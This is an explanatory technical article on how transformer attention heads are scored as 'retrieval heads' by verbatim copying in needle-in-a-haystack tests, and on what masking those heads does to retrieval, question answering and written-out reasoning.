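# Scoring attention heads by verbatim copying, and how far the scores generalise

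## How attention heads read and write, and how they are tested

To answer a question about a document, a large language model must carry information from the prompt into its answer. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, attention heads do this. A head is a small unit, one of hundreds or thousands in a model, that takes information from earlier positions in the text and adds a result at the current position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, reported that a small share of heads carries most of the information when a model recites a fact from a long prompt, and they named these retrieval heads. They identified them with a copy score (they call it a retrieval score), which measures how often the token a head attends to most is the token the model is writing. They hoped that knowing the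 heads would help reduce hallucination and shrink the memory a model needs for a long prompt. For both uses, it matters whether a score based on verbatim copying still finds the right heads when the model paraphrases or reasons.

### Tokens, layers and attention weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a word is split can depend on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token with a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. The model produces text one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in that paper's models). The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always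 picks the most probable token.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. A layer has an attention part, made of several heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP, which processes each position on its own. Only the heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

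What a head moves depends first on its attention weights. At the current position $t$ the head computes a query vector $q_t$, and at every position $j$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key vector $k_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they form a distribution over the text so far. A head's most-attended token is the one with the largest weight, though that weight may be small in a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

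### Where a head reads and what it writes

The weights settle where the head reads. They leave open what it does with what it finds there. For that the head has separate machinery: it turns the vector at each position into a value vector $v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream in proportion to the weight. The write that comes from position $j$ is

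$$o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j$$

and the head's whole output is the sum of these over all positions. Elhage and colleagues call the first half of a head the query-key circuit and the second half the output-value circuit. To show that one can study the two apart, they propose a thought experiment: run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they studied, which have no MLPs, everything left in the second run is plain linear arithmetic.

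A head's write affects the text only through its effect on the next token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_y$ with the residual stream is the logit of $y$, a raw score, and a softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as above) turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a head's write adds $u_y \cdot o_{t,j}$ to the logit of each possible next token $y$.

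In this example, only three context tokens matter, "Mia", "loves" and "Paris". Three heads give them the same weights, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, at the position where the answer begins, but the heads differ in their output-value part. All the numbers are invented, including the 5 that stands for the strength of a write at full weight. The token "loves" adds nothing in any row.

| What the output-value part does | Change to logit of "Paris" | Change to logit of "France" | Change to logit of "Mia" |
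|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the name it reads | 0.8 × 5 = +4.0 | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 |
| Turns a city into its country | 0 | 0.8 × 5 = +4.0 | 0 |
| Writes against the name it reads | 0.8 × (−5) = −4.0 | 0 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

If these were the only three candidates and they started with equal probabilities, the copying head would raise the probability of "Paris" to about 95%, the country head would raise "France" to about 96%, and the contrary head would lower "Paris" to about 1%. The three heads have identical attention weights, so the weights alone can't distinguish them.

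All three are plausible. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found heads that put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many names through the output-value part alone. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that attend to names and lower those names' logits, and they speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. For the country head, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use the same Paris-to-France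 case to explain how a head can retrieve something without copying it.

Copying is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads by one summary measure of the output-value part, but they were not satisfied with any single definition. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of a nearby word, which is copying only in a loose sense because no token is reproduced exactly.

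The sum $u_y \cdot o_{t,j}$ also captures only a head's direct effect, and leaves out its effect through later layers, which can read and transform what the head wrote. Even the direct effect is approximate, because a normalisation step before the unembedding rescales everything.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The standard retrieval task is Greg Kamradt's test, which dates from November 2023, when it was run on GPT-4 and then on Claude 2.1. PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack*, the page for the original software, describes the method. The tester puts a stray fact (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats this with different needle depths and text lengths. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a later implementation, by default tries 15 lengths from 10,000 to 120,000 tokens with 15 needle positions at each, and uses a language model to grade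 the answers from 1 to 10.

The needle has to be something the model could not have known, because otherwise the model might answer correctly from facts stored in its weights during training, which would not be evidence of retrieval. Wu and colleagues used needles such as a tip that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and checked the model's output by hand to make sure it could not answer without the needle. Invented facts can also cause grading errors. One needle in the Inspect version is the claim that the Virtual Rocket Band was the first band to perform on the Moon, and the grading model marked some correct answers down because no band has ever performed there.

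In this form, the test measures recitation, because the needle contains the answer word for word and a model that repeats the needle gets full marks.

### Switching heads off

A head that puts most of its attention weight on the needle while the model recites it may be contributing to the answer, but the model might have answered just as well without that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence that made researchers wary of inferring a head's importance from its attention. Jain and Wallace (2019) produced very different attention patterns that led to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. Michel and colleagues disabled heads and found that those with the highest average attention were not necessarily the ones needed for the task.

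Disabling heads, or ablation, has since become the usual check. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero, which is roughly what people mean by masking a head. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value, and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Later layers may rely on that average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

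*Thinking Sparks! (2025)*, a paper on heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output on a prompt $x$ as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over the reference set and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to that prompt. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. What survives mean ablation therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. One name always appears twice in their ordinary test sentences, so an average over those would have kept information about the repetition, which is a clue to the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust (2024)* adds resample ablation, which swaps in the head's output from another prompt and, like mean ablation, keeps the model closer to its normal range of activity than zero ablation does.

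"Mean ablation" does not always refer to the same operation. Gema and colleagues replace the head's query vector with an average one and leave the rest of the head unchanged. This changes which positions the head reads from, so the output-value part processes and writes information from the wrong positions.

With any ablation method, researchers also disable the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because a model that has lost 50 heads may do worse at everything simply because of the number lost. If disabling the random set does little harm and disabling the chosen set ruins the answers, the damage comes from which heads were disabled rather than how many. This control cannot distinguish heads that serve retrieval from heads that the model needs for nearly everything. Distinguishing them requires running the same ablation on tasks that need no retrieval, such as simple arithmetic.

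A small drop is also ambiguous, because other heads can compensate for a disabled one. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, other heads that had done little of this copying before began to do it. If two heads do the same work, removing either one alone makes it look dispensable. This is a good reason to disable heads in groups and to doubt any verdict on a single head.

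Activation patching measures how much of a model's answer one component can restore, whereas ablation tests whether the model can do without that component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method with three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores the activity of every component. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activity with its stored activity from the clean run. If the model now predicts "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery.

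How the prompt is corrupted can also change the result. Some researchers add random noise to the landmark's vector instead of swapping the landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall by patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, and the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping.

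### CopyNet and induction heads

Wu and colleagues name two earlier pieces of work as the inspiration for their score. The older is CopyNet, which Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) built in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. It is a recurrent network, the kind of language model that came before transformers. Networks of that kind were bad at repeating things. Told "my name is Chandralekha", a dialogue system ought to greet Chandralekha, but a rare name may not be in its vocabulary at all. CopyNet gets round this by scoring two sets of options for every output word: each word $y$ in its vocabulary gets a "generate" score $\psi_g(y)$, and each word $x_j$ in the input gets a "copy" score $\psi_c(x_j)$. For a word that is in both, the probability is

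$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(y)} + \sum_{j:\,x_j = y} e^{\psi_c(x_j)}\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the total over all options, so the two modes compete for the same probability. On an artificial task that required writing a random string out twice, CopyNet was right 98.3% of the time, against 22.3% for a recurrent network with ordinary attention and 1.5% for one without. Its copy mode leaves no gap between reading and writing, because a high score on an input word just is a high probability of producing that word. Gu and colleagues designed it that way. Nothing in a transformer head guarantees it.

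Transformers nonetheless learn to copy without anyone building it in. Induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, they make B more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat on the mat". This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The later head, the induction head proper, can then find the position whose preceding token matches the current token, and it copies the token at that position.

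Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. The definition tests the read and the write separately. They also argue that in large models the same heads can complete a pattern with a token that is only similar to the earlier one. Their example is translation, where the head finds the matching word in the other language and promotes the translation of the word that followed it. They acknowledge that the evidence for this in large models is mostly correlational.

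Wu and colleagues hypothesised, based on CopyNet and induction heads, that long-context models contain heads that copy conditionally. These heads would find the passage needed to answer the question and copy it into the answer token by token.

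## How the copy score is computed

Wu and colleagues turned this hypothesis into a score. The score is simple to calculate but involves several choices, which sometimes differ in later papers that use it.

### Scoring a head on one prompt

Wu and colleagues insert a needle $k$ into a haystack $x$, where it fills a range of positions $i_q$. The model then answers the question by greedy decoding. For each token of the answer, they record the position each head attends to most.

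A head computes its attention weights before the model chooses its next token. Suppose the model has written "eat a" and is about to write "sandwich". The step counts only if the head's largest weight is already on "sandwich" in the needle, the token after the matching words. Induction heads also attend to the token that follows a match.

Call the token that the model generates at step $t$ $y_t$, and the head's most-attended position $j^*_t$. Wu and colleagues count the step as a copy if it meets two conditions:

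1. The token $y_t$ occurs in the needle.
2. The position $j^*_t$ lies inside the needle, and the token there is $y_t$.

The second condition implies the first, so in practice there is one check per step. Gema and colleagues write it as a product of two yes-or-no terms, each equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}[j^*_t \in i_q]\cdot \mathbf{1}[x_{j^*_t} = y_t]$$

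The tokens that pass form the set $g_h$ for head $h$. The copy score is the size of this set relative to the needle:

$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

In the 2025 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues shorten the numerator to $|g_h|$. This doesn't change the score, because $g_h$ contains only needle tokens.

The copy score does not use the output-value part of the head, so a head that lowers the logit of the token it attends to gets the same credit as one that raises it, provided the model still generates that token. Saying that a head "copied" a token therefore means only that the head attended to that token and the model generated the same one.

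### A ten-token example

Take the needle "Every Tuesday the baker hides a silver coin in bread", and assume each word is one token. The model recites all ten words correctly. The three heads below are invented.

| Head | Where its largest weight falls | Weight on the correct needle token | Copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the correct needle token at nine steps; at "the", on a different "the" in the haystack | 0.06 at those nine steps | 9/10 = 0.9 |
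| B | On the correct needle token for "a silver coin"; otherwise on the first token of the prompt | 0.70 at those three steps | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| C | Always on the first token of the prompt, with weight 0.50 | 0.40 at all ten steps | 0/10 = 0 |

Head A gets no credit for "the" because it fails the position condition. It attended to an occurrence of the word in the wrong place, and common words like this appear throughout a long haystack.

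At every step, head C puts more than six times as much weight on the correct token as head A does, but the correct token always ranks second. This could easily happen in a real model. Heads often place a large weight on the first few tokens of a prompt, which is known as an attention sink, and Wu and colleagues note that these tokens contribute little to the output. If head C's top-ranked token is one of these, most of head C's output comes from the needle. Head C could then contribute more to the answer than head A and still have a copy score of 0.

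Counting only the top position is still reasonable, partly because the measure is comparable across prompt lengths. Attention weights sum to one, so they shrink as a prompt gets longer, and a fixed cut-off on the weight would mean different things at 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. A head is also unlikely to get the top position right by luck. A position picked at random from a 10,000-token prompt would be correct about once in 10,000 steps, so a head that picks the correct one for half the needle is almost certainly reading the needle. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head reads the right tokens in order, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

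Another way to score a head is to add up all the attention it places on the needle. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) records this total as a check alongside a score based on the position the head attends to most.

### From one prompt to 600

A score from one prompt could reflect an oddity of its wording, length or needle position, so Wu and colleagues average scores over many prompts. They prepare three sets, each with its own question, needle and haystack. For each set they use 20 lengths spread evenly between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at each length they insert the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end. That makes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 tests per model. A head's final score is its mean score across all 600.

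For each token of the answer, the copy score needs only one row of attention weights per head, or 50,000 weights for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. The full table for that prompt has up to 2.5 billion entries per head, too many to keep for a thousand heads. According to ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a copy of the notes to Wu and colleagues' released code, the software processes the prompt with FlashAttention, a fast implementation that doesn't return the weights, and switches to ordinary attention for the answer. One graphics processor with 80 GB of memory can handle prompts of up to 50,000 tokens.

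Whether 600 tests are enough depends on what one wants to know. Wu and colleagues say that the average score converges after just a few samples, and the notes to the code suggest stopping at 5,000 tokens if time or hardware is limited, because a few samples are enough to reliably find some of the strongest heads. But an appendix to the 2025 version shows that in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 trained further on long texts, the ranking of the top heads shifts considerably in the early tests before most of them settle. In the same appendix, Wu and colleagues increase the number of needles from 10 to 100 for Mistral 7B and find the same heads. This is reassuring, since the standard protocol has only three needles, although it tests more sentences of the same kind rather than a different kind of task.

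*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic (2026)* points out that most models now under study are newer than the needle test, so they may have been trained on its text. That paper's needle tests instead use a freshly generated random string as the "magic word".

### How many heads score highly

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeds 0.1. The table shows how head scores are distributed across the models they scored and in Llama-2-7B-80K, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). The head counts are approximate, except in the last row.

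| Average copy score | Share of heads, all models | Heads in Llama-2-7B-80K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% | 720 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 25–52% | 270 |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% | 33 |
| Above 0.5 (also part of the row above) | 0.1–0.8% | 6 |

The last row needs explanation because the 2025 paper contradicts itself. A figure caption puts 3.2% of the heads in Llama-2-7B-80K above 0.5, while the text gives a maximum of 0.8% for any model. In the list of top heads that ecosyste.ms reproduces, the ten highest scores are 0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40. Six are above 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads. This fits the text's maximum, so the 3.2% must be the share above 0.1.

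These scores drop quickly. Two heads copy almost the whole needle, a few more copy about half of it, and there is no obvious gap near 0.1 in the published figures that would separate retrieval heads from the rest. The second row also groups heads that matched a single token by luck with heads that score 0.09. A needle of 20 tokens and 600 tests give a head about 12,000 chances to match, and one match is enough to lift its score above 0.

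A head can reach an average of 0.1 by copying the entire needle in one test out of ten, or by copying a tenth of the needle every time. Wu and colleagues' description of the threshold as copying in at least 10% of the test cases is therefore not quite accurate. If Head B from the example above copies "a silver coin" from one needle and nothing from the other two, its average is exactly 0.1. It would then not count as a retrieval head if the score has to exceed 0.1.

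Other researchers handle the threshold differently. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) lets the experimenter choose it. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) also uses three needles and 600 samples, but sets the threshold at 0.5 and limits the haystacks to 5,000 tokens to save memory. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) use 0.01 and attribute this value to Wu and colleagues, but the threshold in Wu and colleagues' papers is 0.1.

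With that lower threshold, Patel and colleagues count 183 retrieval heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B (18%) and 203 among the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B (26%). Part of the increase comes from testing in five languages and counting a head if it passes in any of them. Still, the claim that fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads depends partly on the threshold Wu and colleagues chose. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the share would be 0.6% with a threshold of 0.5 and about 30% if any match were enough. The shape of the distribution does seem reliable, with a handful of heads scoring far above nearly all the others.

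*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* keeps the threshold at 0.1 by default and finds that the number of heads that meet it also varies with the lengths of the test prompts, from 81 to 95 in the OLMo model and from 58 to 64 in Qwen. The threshold often doesn't affect masking experiments, because researchers select the top 20 or top 50 heads by rank. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the top 50 would include some heads that score below 0.1.

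Wu and colleagues measured all their distributions on models from 2023 and early 2024, in the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. The pattern is consistent across these families, which is good evidence that it was general at the time for models with 6 to 47 billion parameters. They also warn that the sparsity may depend on the task. A needle test requires almost nothing except retrieval, and they would not necessarily expect so few heads to matter in ordinary conversation.

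### Repeated tokens, short answers and failed tests

The formula treats $g_h$ as a set, so repeated tokens count only once. This doesn't affect the baker example, where all ten words differ. The usual San Francisco needle has 21 words, but "in" and "a" each occur twice. If each word is one token, a head that copies every word has 19 distinct tokens in $g_h$, and dividing by 21 gives a score of about 0.90. If $k$ is also a set, the denominator is 19 and the head scores 1.

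Patel and colleagues remove the ambiguity when they restate the method. They add up the matches over the decoding steps and divide by the needle's length $N$, with a limit of $M = 50$ steps:

$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M} c_t$$

In this version, every match adds $1/N$, including a second "in", and a perfect copying head scores 1. The score has no cap, so the same head would score 2 if the model recited a ten-token needle twice. With natural sentences as needles, the choice between the two versions changes scores by a few hundredths and probably doesn't change the ranking. The choice matters more for repetitive needles, such as long random strings made from a small set of characters.

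The amount of the needle that the model repeats has a larger effect on the score. When asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model may skip the opening of the sentence and start at "eat". It then writes 12 of the needle's 21 words, so no head can score above 12/21, or 0.57, on that test. The answer is complete, but the denominator still includes the nine words the model skipped. A terse model will therefore have lower copy scores than a wordy one, even if their heads work identically. Comparing the number of heads above 0.1 in two models, or in one model before and after it learns to give shorter answers, could be misleading for this reason.

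When the model fails a test, for example by writing "visit the Golden Gate Bridge", few heads can score anything, whatever they normally do. Wu and colleagues judge success by token-level recall, the share of the needle that the answer covers, but they don't mention excluding failed tests when they describe the scoring. Gema and colleagues keep a test only if the model's answer contains more than half of the words in the correct answer, and they say they follow Wu and colleagues in this.

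The two procedures can classify the same head differently. Suppose a model fails 40% of its tests, and a head averages 0.15 on the tests that the model passes and 0 on the rest. The head scores 0.15 with the filter, which makes it a retrieval head, but 0.09 without it, which is too low. The ranking of heads within one model should change less, since including failures lowers all the scores together. The filter also gives shorter prompts more weight, because models tend to fail more often on longer ones.

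In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid free generation. They put the context, the question and the correct answer into the model as one text and score the heads on the supplied answer. Every model is then scored on the same words, so short answers and failures no longer affect the score. The method also works on a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, which was their reason for using it. However, the supplied answer may include words the model would never have written, and for those words the score does not measure how the model produces its own answer.

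A more drastic shortcut does change which heads score highest. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* mainly uses a quick version that checks only whether a head's largest attention weight falls somewhere on the needle at the position where the answer begins, without requiring the token to match. On OLMo, the rank correlation between this version and a stricter copy score with supplied answers is 0.54, where 1 would mean that both rank the heads in the same order. The paper concludes that the heads one finds depend partly on the measure. It is striking that the two versions don't agree more closely, since both use only the largest attention weight.

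### Activation frequency

An average hides whether a head copies a little every time or a lot now and then. Wu and colleagues noticed that some heads follow the needle from beginning to end, while others respond only to a phrase such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". To tell such heads apart, they compute a second number, the activation frequency, which is the share of tests in which a head copies at least one needle token. If $s_i$ is a head's score on test $i$ and there are $T$ tests, the two numbers are

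$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{activation frequency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0]$$

Dividing a head's copy score by its activation frequency gives the average share of the needle that it copies in the tests where it copies anything. For example, two heads could both have a copy score of 0.3. If one copies three tokens out of ten in every test, its activation frequency is 1, far above its copy score. If the other copies the whole needle in 30% of the tests and nothing in the rest, its activation frequency is 0.3, the same as its copy score.

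Wu and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that a head depends on the context and responds only to certain tokens. This is right for the first head in the sense that it copies only part of each needle. The second head also depends on the context, since it does nothing in 70% of the tests, but the gap doesn't show this. Describing a head therefore requires both numbers.

Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K have an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied something in every test. But only six of the Llama model's heads score above 0.5, so at least six of its 12 always-active heads copy no more than half of the needle on average. For the rest of the needle's tokens, their largest attention weight is elsewhere.

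The 600 tests cover 200 combinations of length and depth but use only three needles. An activation frequency of 1 therefore shows that a head finds something in the needle at any depth and any length up to 50,000 tokens, but it is weaker evidence of how the head would respond to other content. For example, a head that reliably matched only the word "in" would have an activation frequency of 1 if all three needles contained that word.

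The partial coverage would explain why, in the masking experiments, a model without its strongest heads often still outputs a fragment of the needle.

### Comparing scores between models

Further training changes the copy scores of a model's heads surprisingly little. Wu and colleagues correlated the scores of three base models with those of their descendants:

| Base model | Descendant | What changed | Correlation |
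|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | More training, on long texts | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Training for conversation | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B | Expansion into a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of the MLPs | 0.91 |

The correlations between families range from −0.02 to 0.04. The 2025 version calls them Spearman correlations in one sentence and Pearson correlations in the next. The difference matters for data like these because a Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few heads with high scores, whereas a Spearman correlation uses only ranks and so gives much more influence to the many heads at or near 0.

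The high correlations support the claim that these heads form during the original training and mostly persist through later training. Llama-2-7B, which was built for prompts of 4,000 tokens, already has much the same high-scoring heads as the version that handles 80,000.

The low correlations deserve less weight. Wu and colleagues take them as evidence of distinct pretraining methods, but correlating two sets of scores requires pairing each head in one model with a head in the other, and there is no natural way to do this between families. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Head 19 in layer 16 of a Llama model therefore has no particular connection to head 19 in layer 16 of a Mistral model. Two models trained by the same method from different random starting points would probably also show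 a correlation near 0. Comparing a model with its descendant makes sense because the descendant inherits the head numbering along with the weights.

Liang and colleagues provide newer evidence on the same point. They trained Hunyuan-A13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, on a further 200 billion tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at successive stages. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 were still in the top 30, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Between later stages, 28 or 29 stayed, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.92. The number of retrieval heads, again defined as those scoring above 0.1, rose over the same training because heads that already scored fairly well scored higher.

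## What masking high-scoring heads does

The copy score measures where a head attends, not whether the model needs that head. Wu and colleagues tested this need by masking heads in order of score, highest first, and comparing the damage with the effect of masking the same number of random heads from outside the high-scoring group. They wrote new needle tests for this, separate from the three sets used to compute the scores.

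### Masking on the needle test

In Llama-2-7B-80K, with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, accuracy was 63.6 after masking the top 20 heads (2% of the total) and 94.7 after masking 20 random ones. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 heads, about 5%, accuracy fell below 50 in Llama-2-7B-80K, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-6B-200K. Masking random heads did much less harm in each model. The same contrast appeared in Jamba, a hybrid model that combines attention with a different mechanism for carrying information along a text.

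*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* repeats the experiment on newer models. The needle is a random five-character passphrase, and an answer with one wrong character scores 0. Zeroing 87 selected heads in OLMo-2-7B took accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and zeroing 58 in Qwen2.5-7B took it from 1.00 to 0.58. Zeroing equal numbers of random heads didn't change accuracy in either model. The selected heads came from the quick version of the score, which doesn't require the tokens to match. Of the heads in Qwen that either this version or a stricter copy score selects, only 22% are selected by both. The 58 zeroed heads may therefore have left out many that copy the passphrase, which could be why Qwen still got more than half the answers right.

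Masking 50 heads in a few layers might do more damage than masking 50 scattered across the model, whichever heads they are, so a stricter control draws the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Wu and colleagues don't mention doing this. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this control on models that read both text and images, with heads chosen by their attention from the question. Masking the selected heads still did more damage than masking the layer-matched ones.

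Masking a group of heads also can't show that every head in it matters. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, ranked heads in vision-language models by attention to the relevant image and by whether the head's output identified that image. Masking heads that ranked highly on both lists did the most consistent damage. The effects of masking heads that ranked highly on only one list were harder to distinguish from those of masking random heads. Some of the top 50 heads by copy score could likewise attend to the right tokens but contribute little.

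### How the answers go wrong

Wu and colleagues sort the wrong answers into three types:

- **Incomplete retrieval:** the model gives part of the needle and omits the rest. One answer recommends Dolores Park on a sunny day but leaves out the sandwich.
- **Hallucination:** the model writes something fluent that the needle doesn't support, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Wrong extraction:** the model answers with an irrelevant passage from the haystack.

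When Wu and colleagues mask the heads scoring above 0.4, roughly the top ten in Llama-2-7B-80K, the model starts to give incomplete answers. The weaker heads that remain recover only fragments. As more heads are masked, the model hallucinates more often, until retrieval fails completely.

The unmasked model can also extract the wrong information, when high-scoring heads are active but attend to the wrong sentence. When it hallucinates, the same heads mostly attend to the first tokens of the prompt, the attention sink. Wu and colleagues conclude that the activity of these heads explains whether an answer is faithful to the prompt.

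When the unmasked model makes an error, the error could also be the reason the heads stop copying. Suppose the model has already written "visit the Golden". Nothing in the needle matches those words, so a head that works like an induction head has nothing to continue from and may attend to the attention sink instead. The masking experiments show that removing the heads causes hallucinations, but not that ordinary hallucinations begin with these heads.

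### Questions about news articles

The needle test rewards recitation, so Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on extractive question answering, where the answer is a piece of information in a document. They took paragraphs from recent news articles, which the model was unlikely to know from training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each. They measured F1, which scores word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

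| Heads masked | Highest copy scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

Wu and colleagues report reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%, but these figures are the differences, in F1 points, between masking high-scoring heads and masking random ones. Compared with the unmasked model, masking high-scoring heads lowered F1 by 8.2 and 23.4 points, or 15% and 42% of the unmasked score. Random masking had almost no effect, so the conclusion is the same with either baseline.

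Masking the second 50 heads lowers performance by another 15.2 points, nearly twice the drop from the first 50. Mistral has 1,024 heads, and at most 6% of heads score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, in any model that Wu and colleagues examined. More than a third of the top 100 must therefore score below the threshold. Either these lower-scoring heads also help with retrieval, or they had been making up for the loss of the first 50. Either way, a list that stops at 0.1 omits heads that matter for this task.

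Masking 100 heads may also damage more than retrieval. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model writes a garbled sentence about gnomes instead of describing a fictional desert with glowing sands. With 100 random heads masked, it answers correctly. Li and colleagues found that masking the top 10% of heads made their model repeat itself far more than masking 5% did, so they chose 5% for their main experiments. One hundred heads are about 10% of the heads in Mistral, so the results with 50 heads masked are easier to interpret.

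### Written-out reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To do this, it must repeatedly copy numbers and names from the question and its own earlier results, and copy-scored heads plausibly do this copying. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with and without written-out reasoning on three datasets: GSM8K (maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that need facts from several paragraphs). They measured accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, and F1 on MuSiQue.

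| Task | Reasoning written out | No masking | Top 50 / 100 masked | Random 50 / 100 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | 45.1 | 22.1 / 2.0 | 34.4 / 21.3 |
| GSM8K | No | 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| MMLU | Yes | 43.6 | 26.1 / 24.8 | 37.6 / 29.3 |
| MMLU | No | 57.0 | 57.2 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 11.4 | 9.3 / 9.9 | 14.2 / 11.3 |
| MuSiQue | No | 17.2 | 16.0 / 14.6 | 14.9 / 12.5 |

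The clearest result is on GSM8K with reasoning, where masking the top 50 heads halves the score and masking the top 100 nearly eliminates it. Masking 50 random heads also lowers the score by 10.7 points, so only about 12 points of the 23-point drop from masking the top 50 are specific to high-scoring heads. MMLU with reasoning shows a similar gap between masking high-scoring and random heads at 50 heads. The gap shrinks at 100 heads, probably because a score of 24.8 is already about what guessing among four options would give.

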